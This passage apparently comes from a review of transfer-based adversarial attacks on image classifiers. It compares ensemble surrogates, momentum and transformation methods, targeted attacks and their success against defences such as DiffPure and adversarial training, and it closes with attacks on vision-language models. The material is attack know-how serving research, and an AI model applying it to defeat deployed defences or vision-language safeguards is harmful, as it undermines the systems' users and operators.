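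Qiu, Duan and colleagues' column of attack success rates on randomised smoothing probably lists the model's accuracy instead. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the listed rates fall as attacks get stronger, from 69.9% for EMI-FGSM to 51.8% for NCS. Subtracting EMI-FGSM's figure from 100 gives 30.1%, almost exactly the benchmark's 30.3%.

### Using several surrogates

Momentum and sampling help an attacker make better use of one surrogate model. Using several surrogates adds information about how models differ and changes the effect of iterating.

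Dong and colleagues used four normally trained networks, held one back as the victim and attacked the other three together. Their single-surrogate results on the same four networks provide the comparison:

| Attack | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 78.8% |

I-FGSM transfers slightly worse than FGSM with one surrogate but almost 18 points better with three. This is strong evidence for the overfitting explanation, because the same ten greedy steps no longer hurt transfer once the example has to fool several models at once. Momentum still adds 21 points, with gains ranging from the 16 points already reported for Inception-v3 to 26 for ResNet-152, the hardest of the four models to fool.

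How the attack combines the models matters as well. The results above come from averaging the logits, the class scores that a network produces before it turns them into probabilities. With weights $w_k$ and logits $l_k$ for the $K$ models, the attack computes

$$l(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,l_k(x)$$

and takes the cross-entropy loss of the result. Averaging the probabilities or the losses instead lowers MI-FGSM's average success from 78.8% to 75.4% or 72.6%.

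The derivative of the loss may explain why. If the attack averages losses, the derivative with respect to model $k$'s true-class logit is $w_k(p_k-1)$, where $p_k$ is the probability that this model gives the true class. If two surrogates have equal $w_k$, and one is already fooled ($p_k = 0.01$) while the other is not ($p_k = 0.99$), the derivative is 99 times as large for the fooled one. If the attack averages logits instead, both models share a single probability $p$ and the derivative is $w_k(p-1)$, so the resistant model counts as much as the fooled one.

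Using an ensemble of surrogates also helps against defended models. Dong and colleagues held out each of their three adversarially trained networks in turn and ran 20-step attacks on the other six models. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out network on 33.7% of images on average, about twice its average with a single surrogate. I-FGSM averaged 15.7%. Two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained, which probably explains part of the improvement.

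Each step needs one gradient evaluation per surrogate, so ten steps on four models cost 40. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran this attack with four convolutional surrogates. Their published average of 66.8% includes all four surrogates, so the fair comparison uses the nine transformers and defences:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average over nine victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, one surrogate | 10 | 27.7% |
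| VMI-FGSM, one surrogate | 210 | 43.4% |
| MI-FGSM, four surrogates | 40 | 52.2% |
| MEF, one surrogate | about 200 | 69.7% |

Simple momentum on four surrogates does better than variance tuning on one and takes a fifth of the computation, but MEF on a single surrogate does best. Extra surrogates can also be combined with a more advanced update. In Qiu, Duan and colleagues' tests, NCS averaged 78.2% on three adversarially trained networks with Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 as joint surrogates, up from 64.5% with Inception-v3 alone.

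In the benchmark, more elaborate ensemble rules do little or no better than equal weighting. On the nine victims, equal weighting averages 52.2%, compared with 51.4% for SVRE, 52.6% for AdaEA, 43.2% for CWA and 51.7% for SMER. Wang, Ge and colleagues cite these four methods when they conclude that adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform equal weighting, but their own results do not support this. An attack that samples new surrogates from a Bayesian posterior does better, but it does so by changing the models rather than their weights.

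### Adding input transformations

The benchmark tests each type of attack separately. Most of its transformation attacks use MI-FGSM to update the image, so their scores already reflect both the transformation and momentum. Wang, Ge and colleagues did not test transformations with the stronger update rules.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues tested NCS combined with transformations, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The averages below cover three normally trained victims and three adversarially trained ones. Each arrow shows the change when the attacker adds NCS to the transformation.

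| Transformation | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| None (NCS alone) | 88.5% | 64.5% |
| Resizing and padding | 67.1% → 90.3% | 32.0% → 76.2% |
| Translation | 51.2% → 85.3% | 28.0% → 78.4% |
| Brightness scaling | 67.8% → 90.8% | 33.1% → 70.3% |
| Mixing in another photograph (Admix) | 67.5% → 89.2% | 24.2% → 63.8% |

NCS greatly improves every transformation, but transformations improve NCS less consistently. Adding resizing to NCS raises success by about two points on normally trained victims and 12 on adversarially trained ones. Adding translation lowers success on normally trained victims but gives the largest gain on adversarially trained ones, so the best combination depends on the intended victim. Admix adds almost nothing to NCS on either group, although it is useful without NCS. The paper also combines NCS with SSM, a frequency-domain transformation,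 but two of those results are identical to the results for SSM alone, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

OPS, a transformation attack, has the highest published average in the benchmark, at 91.2%. It combines transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial example, so it also uses neighbourhood sampling. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images and DiffPure on 88.9%, compared with 68.4% and 44.3% for MEF. The next best transformation attack, L2T, averages 76.4%, slightly below MEF.

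The comparison between OPS and MEF does not hold computation equal. OPS averages gradients over many transformed images, and Wang, Ge and colleagues do not list how many gradients each attack computes, though they recommend that future papers report this number. They also warn against comparing categories directly, because an attacker can combine methods from several categories.

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues earlier searched through mixtures of transformations and momentum rules, using ten surrogates, 5,000 images, ε = 8 and 100 steps. They scored each mixture by the victim models' average accuracy under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM alone and 42.42% under the best mixture, which added uniform noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, and resized and shifted the image, with one altered copy per step.

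That mixture used the previous-gradient look-ahead. Replacing it with NI-FGSM gave a victim accuracy of 42.45%, and replacing it with MI-FGSM gave 42.46%. Looking ahead clearly helps when attacks use no transformations, but it gave no advantage here. More transformations did not always help either. Adding brightness scaling to the best mixture raised the victims' accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%.

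The choice of surrogate mattered much more than the momentum rule. With the same mixture, victim models kept 58.62% accuracy on examples that Li and colleagues computed on Inception-v3, and 32.74% on those computed on ViT-B. Many of the results that established momentum and look-ahead come from Inception-v3, a poor surrogate by this measure.

The search also showed that a method's gain over a weak baseline can disappear when the method is added to a stronger one. With plain iterative updates, NAA, an attack on a network's internal features, lowered the victims' accuracy by 19 points more than I-FGSM did. Added to the best mixture, it left the victims slightly more accurate than the mixture alone did. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on top of a strong combination. Their search, published in 2023, did not include GRA, PGN or MEF, so it leaves open whether those attacks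 would keep their lead. The results for NCS suggest that a large part of the lead would remain after adding one transformation, but none of these studies tested this with the full mixture.

### Targeted attacks

The untargeted results are weak evidence about attacks that must produce a chosen class. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted success for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM never reached 3%, however many iterations they used, while the previous-gradient look-ahead eventually averaged 9.4%. They suggest a targeted attack needs a more accurate direction, since most ways of leaving the correct class do not lead to the chosen one. This would also fit Niu and colleagues' targeted tests, in which gradient-guided sampling outperformed GRA.

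In their review, Wang, Ge and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 iterations instead of ten. Their targeted tables omit the gradient-based attacks, including MEF and PGN. With ResNet-50 as the source model, Everywhere Attack, which optimises many local regions of the image towards the chosen class, averages 41.3%, while L2T, which searches for good combinations of transformations, averages 56.6%. In the text, they nevertheless write that Everywhere Attack performs best and conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better.

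Four of the five defences stop L2T almost completely. Its success rate, the share of images classified as the attacker's chosen class, is 2.9% on DiffPure, 2.7% on NRP, and close to zero on the adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing. The fifth defence, HGD, removes noise from the image before classifying it, and L2T still succeeds on 86.8% of images, compared with 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. OPS is much more successful than L2T against the adversarially trained model (45.2%) and DiffPure (39.1%). But it reaches only 19.7% on VGG-16, an undefended network that L2T fools four times as often.

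Averages that include surrogates are especially misleading for targeted attacks. A plain ensemble attack has a published average success rate of 26.2%, but it succeeds on about 99% of images for three convolutional networks, presumably because they were among the surrogates, and on 40.4% for VGG-16. It averages 0.3% over the other nine models.

Dong and colleagues' winning entry in the targeted track of the NIPS competition also used several surrogates. For budgets below 8, it ran 40 momentum steps on two networks, weighting the adversarially trained one twice as heavily as the ordinary one. For larger budgets, it ran 20 steps on five networks. The method thus included choosing surrogates that resembled the expected defences.

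### Vision-language models

Vision-language models process images and text together, for example to answer questions about a photograph. All the update rules described here can in principle be used to attack them, because each needs only the gradient of some loss with respect to the pixels. The loss often has to change, though. The attack may push the model's internal representation of the image away from that of the matching text, instead of lowering the probability of a class.

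According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, contrastive training, which places matching images and texts close together in a shared space, helps attacks transfer between such models. Attacks that disturb this match can therefore work on models the attacker has not seen. Their review covers work that combines momentum with data augmentation for visual question answering, and other work that optimises the image and text jointly. They also warn that attacks that ignore how image and text interact transfer poorly. An update rule that changes only the image addresses half of that problem, so its rank on ImageNet classifiers may not hold for these models.
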